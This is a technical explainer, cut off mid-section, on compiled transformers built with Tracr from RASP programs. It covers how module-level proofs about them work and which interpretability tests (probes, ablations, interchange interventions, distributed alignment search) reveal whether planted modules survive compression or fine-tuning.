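# Whether the planted modules of compiled transformers survive compression and fine-tuning

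## What a compiled transformer contains and what a proof about its modules needs

A compiled transformer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, whose weights a compiler generates from a program, without training. Researchers know which part of the network carries out each step of the program, so they can test whether an analysis method finds those steps. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, classifies this approach as "neural compilation".

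Knowing a network's parts also lets us prove facts about the whole network from facts about those parts. But later compressing the network into fewer dimensions or training it on a new task changes its weights, which can move, alter or remove the known parts, sometimes with no visible change in the outputs. A proof that relied on the old parts may then no longer apply.

### The residual stream and the layers that use it

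A transformer receives a sequence of tokens (words, letters or other symbols) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each position. Attention layers and MLP layers alternate, and each computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Because layers only add, an early layer's output remains available to later layers unless a layer in between changes it by adding to it.

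An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately. It computes $\sigma(xW_1)W_2$, where $x$ is the vector at that position, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. Moving information between positions is the job of the attention heads, several of which can share a layer. If $x$ now stands for all the positions' vectors stacked as rows, a head computes

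$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^{\top}), \qquad \text{output} = A\,x\,W_{OV}.$$

$W_{QK}$ gives every pair of positions a score, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. $W_{OV}$ determines which directions of the residual stream the head copies from and which it writes to.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language designed around these two kinds of layer. RASP programs operate on sequences, and each variable (an "s-op" in the papers) has one value per position. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

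Elementwise operations compute a new variable position by position, as in `indices + 1`, and correspond to MLP layers. All computation across positions uses two operations, select and aggregate, which together correspond to an attention head. Select compares two variables under some rule and returns a table of true and false entries showing which positions are selected for each position. Aggregate then averages a variable over the selected positions. For example, if the first position selects only itself, the second selects the first two, and the third selects all three, aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20.

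Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many heads and layers a task needs. They stopped short of producing actual weights.

### From program to weights

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built at Google DeepMind, performs that last step and itself runs in six steps.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. It infers which values each variable can take. The vocabulary and the sequence length are finite, so the list is finite too, although it sometimes includes values that never occur.
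3. It translates each node, independently of the others, into an MLP block or an attention block from a library of hand-built designs.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every block comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It builds the residual stream by giving each variable its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others and reserved for that variable through the entire network.
6. It merges blocks that run in parallel and writes out the final weight matrices.

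Compiled transformers have modules because Tracr translates each operation independently and gives every variable its own subspace. Someone can therefore check a block against its operation without looking at the rest of the program, and no other block disturbs the result before a later block reads it. In DeepMind's documentation, for example, one node might write to the first five components of the vector and the next node to the following five. A planted module is the attention head or MLP layer that computes one program variable, together with the residual-stream directions it reads and writes. The match is not always one to one, since RASP's counting operation, `selector_width`, compiles to an attention head followed by an MLP layer.

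Tracr encodes variables as either categorical or numerical. A categorical (one-hot) variable, the default, has one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single dimension, which holds its value. Tracr's attention heads can compare only categorical variables, and averaging over several positions works only for numerical ones.

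### The frac_prevs program

The running example of Lindner and colleagues has three lines and computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The comparison is "less than or equal", so the tokens so far include the current one. The compiled model has 14 residual dimensions, 12 of which hold input embeddings.

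| Dimensions | Number | Content | Written by | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens`: a, b, c, x, bos, pad | 6 | one-hot code of the token | input embedding | MLP layer; the head uses only bos |
| `indices`: 0 to 4 | 5 | one-hot code of the position | input embedding | attention head |
| `one` | 1 | always 1 | input embedding | constant terms |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 or 1 | MLP layer | attention head |
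| `frac_prevs` | 1 | a number from 0 to 1 | attention head | output |

Every input to a Tracr model must start with a "bos" (beginning-of-sequence) token. In RASP, a position can select nothing, but softmax weights always sum to 1, so an attention head must attend to something. The "bos" token gives the head a position it can attend to without affecting the result when nothing else is selected.

The model has four layers, but the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. They are there because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers. On the input bos, x, a, c, x, the working MLP layer writes a 1 into `is_x` at the two x positions. The working attention head then averages `is_x` over the tokens up to each position and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 into `frac_prevs`.

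### Two contracts and a proof

Engineers often verify large systems with assume-guarantee contracts. Under a contract $(A, G)$, a component whose inputs meet the assumption $A$ produces outputs that meet the guarantee $G$. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) gives a simple example, a divider that assumes $y \neq 0$ and guarantees $z = x/y$. In the terms of *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023), a component implements a contract if $G$ holds in every environment that satisfies $A$, so $G$ may fail in environments that violate $A$.

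Lindner and colleagues do not state contracts for frac_prevs, but their construction supplies the content. For the MLP layer:

- Assume that at every position the six token dimensions hold the one-hot code of the token there, `one` holds 1 and `is_x` holds 0.
- Guarantee that the layer adds 1 to `is_x` where the token is x, adds 0 there otherwise, and adds nothing to any other dimension.

For the attention head, number the tokens after bos from 1 and write $b_j$ for the value of `is_x` at token $j$:

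- Assume that the index dimensions hold the one-hot code of each token's position and are empty at bos; that the bos dimension marks the bos position and no other; that `one` holds 1 and `frac_prevs` holds 0; and that each $b_j$ is 0 or 1, with 0 at bos.
- Guarantee that at token $i$ the dimension `frac_prevs` ends up within $\varepsilon$ of $(b_1 + \dots + b_i)/i$, and that the head adds nothing to any other dimension.

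The proof of the whole program follows the order of the layers. The input embedding establishes everything the MLP contract assumes, and the idle first layer doesn't change it. By the MLP contract, $b_j$ is then 1 exactly where token $j$ is x. The MLP layer adds nothing outside `is_x`, so all other dimensions, including the index dimensions and the bos mark, keep their values from the embedding, and the head's assumption is met. By the head's contract, `frac_prevs` is within $\varepsilon$ of the fraction of x's so far. The last layer adds nothing, and the output reads `frac_prevs`. This is a module-level proof, meaning one that combines the contracts of a network's modules into a proof about the whole network.

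There is a general rule for joining two contracts $(A_1, G_1)$ and $(A_2, G_2)$ into one. Rearranged slightly from the version in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), it gives the joint contract $(A, G)$ with

$$G = (A_1 \Rightarrow G_1) \land (A_2 \Rightarrow G_2), \qquad A = (A_1 \land A_2) \lor \neg G.$$

The joint guarantee $G$ requires each component to satisfy its own contract. The joint assumption $A$ is what the pair may assume about the outside world. Its last clause, $\neg G$, covers runs where a component fails although its assumption held. Correct components have no such runs, so the outside world doesn't have to supply what one component already guarantees to the other. In frac_prevs, the head needs `is_x` to be 0 or 1, and the MLP layer guarantees this, so the final statement mentions only input tokens and output fractions, not `is_x`.

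A model this small can be checked without the proof. With four ordinary tokens and at most five positions, there are 1,364 possible inputs, and a laptop can run them all. But each extra position multiplies the number of maximum-length inputs by four, while the argument above stays the same length.

### What the proof relies on

The argument uses four facts about the network, and the compiler supplies all of them.

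A proof about a compiled transformer's modules requires knowing where the model computes each variable, and correct outputs don't show this. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two RASP programs that detect the letter a followed directly by b. One applies a single joint rule, while the other computes "previous is a" and "current is b" separately and then combines them. The two models agree at all 98 positions scored across all 30 sequences of one to four letters, but the joint-rule model has no "previous is a" module for a contract to describe.

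A contract about vectors must also specify how the vectors represent values. Suppose the MLP layer wrote `is_x` as a one-hot pair, with one dimension for "true" and another for "false". All the information would be there, but the head's contract would still fail if the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix read the number from the wrong dimension.

The proof also needs there to be no interference between directions. Both contracts end with "adds nothing to any other dimension", and the step from the MLP layer to the head depends on that clause. Suppose the direction for the token a leaned slightly towards the direction for `is_x`, so that every a added 0.2 to the number the head reads. On x, a, c, x the head would produce 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.55 instead of the correct 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The head would still be averaging correctly, but its inputs would violate the assumption that each $b_j$ is 0 or 1.

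Finally, the arithmetic has to be exact or its error bounded, which is why the head's guarantee contains an $\varepsilon$. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) notes that softmax weights are never exactly 0 without a mask. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1, bos a score of 1/2 and everything else 0, then multiplies all scores by 100. The head therefore gives bos a weight of $e^{-50}$ relative to each selected token, and gives unselected tokens far less. In exact arithmetic $\varepsilon$ is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, much smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit numbers. Margins are not always this large. Yang and colleagues describe a module whose possible outputs get closer together as the input gets longer, so it cannot feed a module that requires a fixed gap between them.

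An ordinary trained network comes with none of these facts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest of K numbers, but they had to reverse-engineer the mechanism first. They name the accumulation of errors with no recognisable structure as a key obstacle.

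### Superposition

Of the four facts, freedom from interference is most obviously at risk when the residual stream shrinks. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, so a network that stores more than $d$ features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed superposition in small trained networks, including one that arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Neighbouring unit vectors in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, so if two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, a plain readout of either gives 1.31 instead of 1.

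*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts features as superposed when their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover every feature to a stated tolerance. Requiring overlap excludes a rotation of the whole residual stream, which looks similar because every coordinate comes to mix several variables. The directions remain orthogonal under such a rotation, and rotating back restores them exactly. A module-level proof therefore still holds after a known rotation, once the coordinates are changed to match. Overlap is harder to correct for, because the error it causes depends on which other features are active.

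### Why compress or retrain a compiled model at all

Compiled models are convenient, but they are wasteful and look very little like the networks people want to understand. Tracr reserves a subspace for each variable in every layer, including layers where nothing uses it. In frac_prevs, the dimensions for a, b and c contribute nothing to the answer, and half the layers are idle. Sparse weights seem to be common when weights are written rather than learned. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), large language models wrote networks for a game directly as numbers, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights in one network were non-zero.

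Tracr's models also lack layer normalization, a step in most real transformers that rescales each position's vector before a layer reads it. With layer normalization, the size of a numerical variable would depend on everything else in the vector. Every variable in a compiled model also lines up with the coordinate axes, so an analysis tool can do well by exploiting an alignment that trained networks lack. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat passing tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for such tools.

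Training can also produce a different algorithm. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but the one-layer transformers that Weiss and colleagues trained to sort averaged 99.0% accuracy. These networks appear to have relied on the small alphabet, counting how often each token occurs.

So researchers try to make compiled models more realistic while keeping the known structure. Lindner and colleagues compressed frac_prevs and a sorting program into smaller residual streams. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) instead trained new transformers to carry out the same computations as compiled ones, with weights distributed more like those of ordinary networks. Eight of the 30 candidate programs were usable. Another 21 produced a trained network that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and one did not compile in time.

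## Choosing a test for whether a module is still there

A claim that a module "survived" compression or further training can mean several things. The MLP layer of frac_prevs, which was compiled to write `is_x`, illustrates them.

| Outcome | How it would look for `is_x` |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The layer writes 0 or 1 into the original `is_x` dimension, and the attention head reads it there. |
| Moved | The layer writes the same number along a rotated direction, or one that overlaps with other variables, and the head reads along that direction. |
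| Re-encoded | The layer writes the variable in another form, such as a one-hot pair, and the head has adapted to it. |
| Unused | The layer still writes `is_x`, and an observer can read it off, but no later layer uses it. |
| Replaced | The network produces the same fractions by another algorithm, without the planted `is_x` step. |

These five can overlap, and no single test separates them all. A variable can move and change encoding at once, and if `is_x` is unused while the outputs are still right, something else must have replaced it.

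### Comparing outputs and activations

The simplest test is to run the changed model on inputs with known answers and count how many it gets right. A low score reveals damage, but all five outcomes can score 100%, so a perfect score doesn't show which one occurred. The score also depends on the inputs. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) took models that counted one letter and trained them to count another. In some of the training data the two counts always differed by the same amount, so a model could score perfectly by counting the old letter and adding a constant. Detecting that shortcut requires testing on strings where the difference varies.

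Layer-by-layer cosine similarity, which Lindner and colleagues used on their compressed models, compares two models' internal activations. The tester runs the original and the changed model on the same inputs, expresses each layer's output in the same coordinates, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. A harmless rotation lowers the score just as real damage does, unless the tester undoes the rotation first.

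A high score can also mislead. The residual stream of frac_prevs after the MLP layer has four entries equal to 1 at each x: the token, the position, `one` and `is_x`. Deleting `is_x` lowers the cosine to $\sqrt{3}/2 \approx 0.87$ at each x and leaves it at 1 for every other letter, so the average on x, a, c, x is still 0.93 even though the variable is gone. Cosines also don't depend on length. If the MLP layer wrote 0.5 at every x instead of 1, its output would still have a cosine of 1 with the original, but the head would output half the correct fraction.

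Attention maps show the weights $A$ that a head gives to each position. They are unusually readable in compiled models. In Jain and colleagues' compiled counter, for example, all tokens attend only to the letter being counted. A harmless rotation doesn't change a map, because a head whose $W_{QK}$ has rotated along with the residual stream produces the same weights. But a map shows only which positions a head attends to, so it doesn't show changes in the head's $W_{OV}$. MLP layers have no attention map, so this test doesn't apply directly to the layer that writes `is_x`.

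A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. The tester records activations at one layer for many inputs, labels them with the values the program computes, fits the classifier and scores it on new inputs. Probes can find a variable that has moved, and often one whose encoding has changed, so they are good for checking whether information has been lost, but they can't show whether later layers use that information.

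A successful probe also doesn't prove that the module did anything. In frac_prevs, a probe can read `is_x` perfectly from the input embedding, before the MLP layer has run, because the one-hot token code already has an entry for x. Jain and colleagues probed after every block and used the original model's scores as a baseline, which helps show where a variable first becomes readable.

### Deleting parts and retraining

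If the changed model fails at its old task, the old module may be gone, or it may still be working under a wrapper, a small learned change on top of it that alters the output. Pruning can help to tell which. Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose removal would most improve a fine-tuned model's performance on the old task, deleted them, and tested the model on that task again. In counting models that were trained rather than compiled, deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved old-task performance when fine-tuning had used a small learning rate.

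A recovery after so few deletions, with no retraining, is good evidence that the old computation was still there. Recovery after many deletions would be weaker evidence, because choosing which parts to remove is a kind of training, and enough choices could create a behaviour instead of uncovering one. Pruning also doesn't show whether the recovered module has its old directions or encoding.

Deletion has a second use, called ablation, in which the tester removes what a module writes and checks whether the network's output changes. If it doesn't, the network probably isn't using the module, though some networks have backup parts that take over when another part fails.

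Relearning speed is a more indirect measure. The tester retrains the changed model on the old task, counts the steps until it succeeds, and does the same with a control network that never had the module. Without the control, fast relearning could just mean that the task is easy. In one of Jain and colleagues' comparisons, fine-tuned models recovered the old skill in about 3,000 steps, while the control took 4,500 and needed a higher learning rate. In more favourable cases, recovery took 100 to 1,000 steps. Fast relearning suggests that something reusable remains, which could be an unused module, a wrapped one or just helpful fragments. Retraining also changes the weights, so the tester should use a copy of the model.

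### Interchange interventions

To find out whether a network uses a variable, change the variable and see what happens. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe the standard procedure, the interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a source input and record the part that should hold the variable.
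2. Run it on a base input, but replace that part with the recorded values.
3. Make the same replacement in the program.
4. Check whether the network's output matches the program's.

The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

One test of frac_prevs uses x, a, c, x as the base and a, a, c, x as the source, and replaces the base's `is_x` value at the first token with the source's. The values of `is_x` become 0, 0, 0, 1, so the program predicts the fractions 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. An unchanged model outputs these fractions, up to its tiny rounding error.

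Now suppose that training has changed only the head's $W_{OV}$, which now takes its values from the x entry of the token code instead of the `is_x` dimension. The two always hold the same number, so every output and every vector in the residual stream stays the same. Accuracy is perfect, cosine similarity is 1 at every layer, the attention map is identical, and a probe on the `is_x` dimension is right every time. But the model still outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 after the swap, because nothing reads the `is_x` dimension that the tester changed.

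Even this dead variable would get an IIA of 62.5% if inputs consisted of random letters from a, b, c and x. The base and source would agree about `is_x` at a given position 5/8 of the time, and swapping would then change nothing in either the program or the network, which counts as a match. Testers should therefore also report the score on those swaps for which the program predicts a change.

Interchange interventions can't detect a change in encoding, because they copy whatever values the module writes. If the MLP layer wrote 2 instead of 1 at every x and the head halved it, every swap would still pass. Telling an unchanged module from a re-encoded one requires looking at the values themselves.

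Swaps on fixed dimensions also fail when a variable is still present but has moved. Geiger and colleagues give a two-neuron network that computes "p and q", with inputs of 0 or 1, by rotating the inputs through 20°, adding the two results and subtracting 1.8. A positive total means true, and the network is right on all four inputs. Suppose a tester runs it on the base input (0, 1) but gives the first neuron the value it has on the source input (1, 1). The program's answer for this swap is true, but the network's total is $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, which means false. If the tester rotates the two neurons back before swapping, the total is 0.08, which correctly means true.

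### Searching for a variable that has moved

Usually nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. The tester picks a layer and a number of dimensions for the variable, and freezes the network. For a base vector $h_b$ and a source vector $h_s$, the swap becomes

$$h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b),$$

where $P$ projects onto the candidate subspace. The rest of the network then runs on $h'$. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace, and only the subspace, until the outputs match the program's predictions as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* adds a way to learn the number of dimensions too; that version (2023) is called Boundless DAS.

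Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. In the first layer, which has 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces for the two equality variables with an IIA of 1.00. The best search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60. On a language model, DAS found a subspace that aligned perfectly with whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But a second search split that subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The subspace therefore held the two words, from which later layers could compute entailment, rather than the entailment variable itself.

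The same mistake is easy to make with frac_prevs. In the altered model above, a DAS search could find the x entry of the token code, which would make `is_x` appear to have survived even though the MLP layer has become irrelevant. Running the search both before and after the module helps prevent this mistake, because finding the variable after the module is no evidence that the module produced it if the variable was already there before.

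### Can a search find anything it looks for?

The main objection to DAS is that a search with enough freedom will succeed whatever the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this for alignment maps, the functions that re-express a layer's activations before the swap. In ordinary DAS the map is a rotation. They allow any invertible map and show that one always exists which aligns the network perfectly with any chosen algorithm, provided that:

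- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs give different activations in every layer;
- every output is reachable from some activation in every layer;
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces different activations, a complex enough map can identify the inputs used in a swap and send the result to an activation that produces the desired answer, in which case the map contains the algorithm. A compiled model does little to prevent this, because it has a finite set of inputs and its residual stream keeps the token and position codes throughout.

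Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. In one task, a model from Pythia, a family of open language models, had to name who receives something in a sentence about two people. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA even when the model's weights were random and it couldn't do the task.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, these came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores tracked the model's actual ability. Linear maps could miss a causal variable that is encoded non-linearly, as some are in small recurrent networks, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of this in a pretrained large language model. The restriction is easier to defend for compiled models, because the planted encodings start out linear and the tester knows their original locations.

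The other reply is to test on held-out inputs, though the result can depend on which inputs are held out. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did well on new sentences that used names from the training set, but IIA was low when all the names were new. For a compiled model, that suggests holding out whole lengths or letter combinations instead of a random sample of strings.

Both precautions are needed, because even a single direction found by rotation can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen. One direction may differ between inputs but have no effect on the output, while another can affect the output but normally stays constant. A swap along the diagonal between them uses the difference in the first to change the value along the second.

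The altered frac_prevs model has such a pair. Its `is_x` dimension varies but has no effect on the output, and its `frac_prevs` dimension is always 0 before the head runs, though anything added to it goes straight to the output. Swapping along the diagonal adds half the difference in `is_x` to `frac_prevs`. On two-letter inputs, changing the second letter to or from x should change the second fraction by 1/2, so every swap at that position gives the right answer. A tester who checked only these swaps would report 100% IIA for a variable the network ignores. Three-letter inputs show the error, because the third fraction should change by 1/3 but stays the same.

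In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found similar combinations in working language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Llama 3.1-8b, one combination appeared to control the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Deleting its two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%, so the model hardly relied on them. An ablation like this takes little compute and can check any successful search.

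Two controls show how much of a DAS score comes from the search itself. One is to run the same search on a random network of the same shape, and the other is to run it on the model for a program the model is known not to implement. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks and found that it could raise IIA only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

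All the interventions so far start from a known program. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead ask whether two networks work the same way, without needing to know how either one works. Their method, Congruity, makes several variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then measures how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's. The score is near 0 if variants of the same network are consistently closer to each other than to variants of the other network, and near 1 if the two groups are indistinguishable.

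Sun and Toneva tested this on six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two check for duplicates. For each program, they trained 100 networks of different sizes to respond to interventions as the program does, and all were at least 96% accurate. Networks for the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between networks for different sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-detecting groups.

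That is useful for spotting a replaced algorithm. But Congruity doesn't locate any variable, and its linear maps absorb rotations, so it can't distinguish an unchanged module from a moved one. It can also miss an unused variable. The original and altered versions of frac_prevs have identical activations, and deleting the dead `is_x` from the altered one doesn't change the result of a linear comparison, because `is_x` can be recovered from the token code. Compiled models also contain few spare parts to change, so a tester may have to train the variants, as Sun and Toneva did.

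### An order for the tests

It makes sense to begin with the tests that leave the tester the fewest choices, since each choice is another chance to find a module that isn't there.

1. Check the outputs, on every possible input if the model is small enough. Otherwise include inputs on which likely shortcuts fail. If the model has lost its old task, try pruning before concluding that the module is gone.
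2. Inspect the numbers in the module's planted directions and run interchange interventions on them. After compression with a known matrix, use that matrix to locate the directions. If the numbers match the compiler's and the swaps have the predicted effects, the module is unchanged and no search is necessary. If only the swaps succeed, it is re-encoded.
3. If the swaps fail, ablate everything the module writes. No effect on the output points to an unused module, and if the outputs are still correct, another part of the network has replaced it. Probes before and after the module show whether its variable is still readable.
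4. If the ablation does have an effect, run DAS with a rotation. Hold out whole kinds of input, and include a random network and a wrong program as controls. Ablate the subspace that DAS finds. If it passes, the variable has moved, and the angles between the recovered directions show whether it now overlaps with others.
5. If DAS fails, the variable may have a non-linear encoding or the network may be running a different algorithm. Test other candidate programs in the same way, or use Congruity to compare the network with known implementations.
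6. Measure relearning speed last, on a copy, when the earlier tests leave open whether anything of the module remains.

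## Compressing a compiled model into a smaller residual stream

Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, so removing dimensions directly tests whether planted modules survive. Lindner and colleagues compressed frac_prevs and a sorting program. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compressed a reversal program and another sorting program, and measured the results differently. Four small programs are not much evidence, but in one of them the encoding of a planted variable seems to have changed while the model's answers stayed almost perfect.

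### One matrix for every read and write

The method of Lindner and colleagues has four steps.

1. Compile the program into a model with a residual stream of $D$ dimensions.
2. Choose a smaller number $d$ and create a matrix $W$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Row $w_i$ is the direction that will stand for the old dimension $i$.
3. Wherever the model writes a vector $v$ to the residual stream, write $vW$ instead. Wherever a layer reads the stream's contents $r$, give it $rW^{\top}$.
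4. Freeze all other weights and train $W$ by gradient descent.

A layer that reads back a stored vector $v$ therefore receives $vWW^{\top}$. For variable $i$ it gets

$$|w_i|^2\,v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_j \cdot w_i)\,v_j ,$$

which is the variable itself, possibly rescaled, plus some of every variable whose direction overlaps with its own. The read would be perfect for every possible $v$ only if $WW^{\top}$ were the identity matrix. That can't happen when $d < D$, because the rank of $WW^{\top}$ is at most $d$. Some variables have to shrink, vanish or overlap.

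Training minimises the average over inputs of two losses added together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_i \big\lVert h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The output loss compares the compiled model's output $f(x)$ with the compressed model's output $\hat f_W(x)$, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. The layer-matching loss compares the two models' outputs at each layer $i$. Because the layers are frozen, they still produce vectors with $D$ labelled entries before $W$ shrinks them, so the loss can compare them entry by entry. Lindner and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight and found that other weightings made little difference.

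Each run trained for 300,000 steps with 256 inputs per step, which took between one and four hours on two CPU cores. The optimiser was AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, and the learning rate fell from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ over the first half of training. Lindner and colleagues left the code for this experiment out of Tracr's public repository, so anyone repeating it has to write their own.

A layer can behave differently after compression even if its weights are frozen. Multiplying $W$ into the neighbouring matrices gives an ordinary transformer with $d$ dimensions, in which a head has $W^{\top}W_{QK}W$ in place of $W_{QK}$ and $W^{\top}W_{OV}W$ in place of $W_{OV}$. Every module in the compressed model is therefore new, made from the old weights and a learned change of coordinates. The layer-matching loss penalizes changes in the modules' behaviour, but a large enough reduction in output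 loss can outweigh that penalty.

### Looser set-ups and what they cost

Lindner and colleagues mention three ways to give training more freedom. They note that, in general, more freedom may produce more realistic models but ties them less closely to the program. The algebra shows what would be lost with each option.

If each layer had its own matrix, a variable would no longer have a single direction. The MLP layer of frac_prevs might write `is_x` along one direction and the attention head might read it along another. A tester would then need a separate table of overlaps for every pair of writing and reading layers, instead of the one table for the whole network that a shared $W$ requires.

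With separate matrices for reading and writing, the head could read `is_x` from exactly the direction where the input embedding stores the token x, and receive nothing from the MLP layer. A shared $W$ rules this out, because the head reads `is_x` along the same direction $w_{\text{is\_x}}$ the MLP layer writes it in. The MLP layer's `is_x` therefore reaches the head scaled by $|w_{\text{is\_x}}|^2$. If that is zero, the direction is zero, and the head can't read the token code through it either.

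Training the layers' own weights along with $W$ would remove the last constraint keeping the model faithful to the program, because a layer could then learn a different operation altogether. Lindner and colleagues chose the strictest option in all three respects, so any departure from the program in their results occurred under conditions that favoured fidelity.

### frac_prevs: from 14 dimensions to 6

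The compressed frac_prevs model does its task about as well as the original down to roughly $d = 6$, below which the loss rises. The program uses at most ten of the original 14 dimensions, so dropping the entries for a, b, c and pad would not be enough to reach six.

Lindner and colleagues examined the matrix of dot products between the rows of $W$ at $d = 8$ to see how compression had affected the variables. (This is $WW^{\top}$ in the notation above; they print it as $W^{\top}W$.) A diagonal entry shows how strongly a variable survives, and an off-diagonal entry shows how much two variables overlap.

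| Variables | What happened at $d = 8$ |
|---|---|
| x entry of the token code, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` | mostly kept separate dimensions |
| entries for a, b and c | discarded |
| position entries | kept, in overlapping directions |
| `is_x` and the x entry | shared part of their space |

When Lindner and colleagues kept the first eight components from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of reducing dimensions, the result differed from the learned $W$. PCA keeps the directions along which the data vary most, whether or not the model uses them. With four equally likely letters and five positions, the entry for `a` has a variance of 0.19 and `frac_prevs` only about 0.09, even though `frac_prevs` is the answer and the entry for `a` is useless. The learned $W$ kept `frac_prevs` and `is_x` and dropped the entry for `a`, because its training measured the effect on the computation.

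The overlap between positions fits what researchers already knew about superposition, because only one position entry is active at a time and two never have to be read together. But the attention head is sensitive to small errors because Tracr multiplies its scores by 100. If overlap lowers one selected token's score from 1 to 0.99, that token gets only $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ times the weight of the others, and the head no longer computes a plain average. For the outputs to stay accurate, $W$ must keep the scores of all selected positions very nearly equal. The compiled head's error bound of $2 \times 10^{-22}$ doesn't carry over to the compressed head, so a proof would need a new bound.

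### Why is_x and the token x can share space

`is_x` and the x entry overlap for a different reason. The two are often active together, since the x entry is 1 whenever `is_x` is 1. Their overlap causes no errors because no later layer needs to tell them apart.

Two variables could even share a single dimension without any error. Suppose the x entry has a direction of length 1, and `is_x` lies along the same line with length 0.618. At each x, the MLP layer reads a 1 from the token code and writes its usual 1 into `is_x`. When the head reads `is_x`, it gets 0.618 from the token code plus $0.618^2 \approx 0.382$ from the MLP layer, for a total of 1. At every other letter it gets 0. The model's outputs and the layer outputs are still correct, so neither loss goes up.

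The module has still changed. The MLP layer supplies only 38% of the number the head reads, and deleting its output at an x would leave the head with 0.618 instead of 0. The original contract for the MLP layer also fails because it requires `is_x` to hold 0 before the layer runs, and a read there now gives 0.618 at each x. Lindner and colleagues observed partial sharing, not this extreme case, and did not report how much of the head's input came from each source. A tester can calculate these shares from $W$, using the dot product of the two directions and the squared length of the `is_x` direction.

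In preliminary experiments, Lindner and colleagues also altered the training inputs to change how much information two variables shared, and the pattern of overlaps changed too. Earlier models of superposition didn't explain this. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that most work on superposition has used sparse, uncorrelated features. The variables of a program are rarely like that, because each is computed from others. A model compressed on one input distribution may therefore store the same program differently from a model compressed on another.

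On the whole, though, frac_prevs came through well. The cosine similarity between the compiled and compressed layer outputs was close to 1.

### sort_unique: right answers, different encoding

The second program, sort_unique, sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, and that count, `target_pos`, is the number's position in the sorted list. On the input 3, 5, 4, 2, the counts are 1, 3, 2, 0.

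The compiled model counts in two layers. An attention head spreads its weight evenly over bos and the $w$ smaller numbers, so bos gets a weight of $1/(1+w)$. The MLP layer converts this fraction back into $w$ and writes it as a one-hot code. A second attention head then fills each output position by attending to the number whose `target_pos` equals that position, which gives 2, 3, 4, 5.

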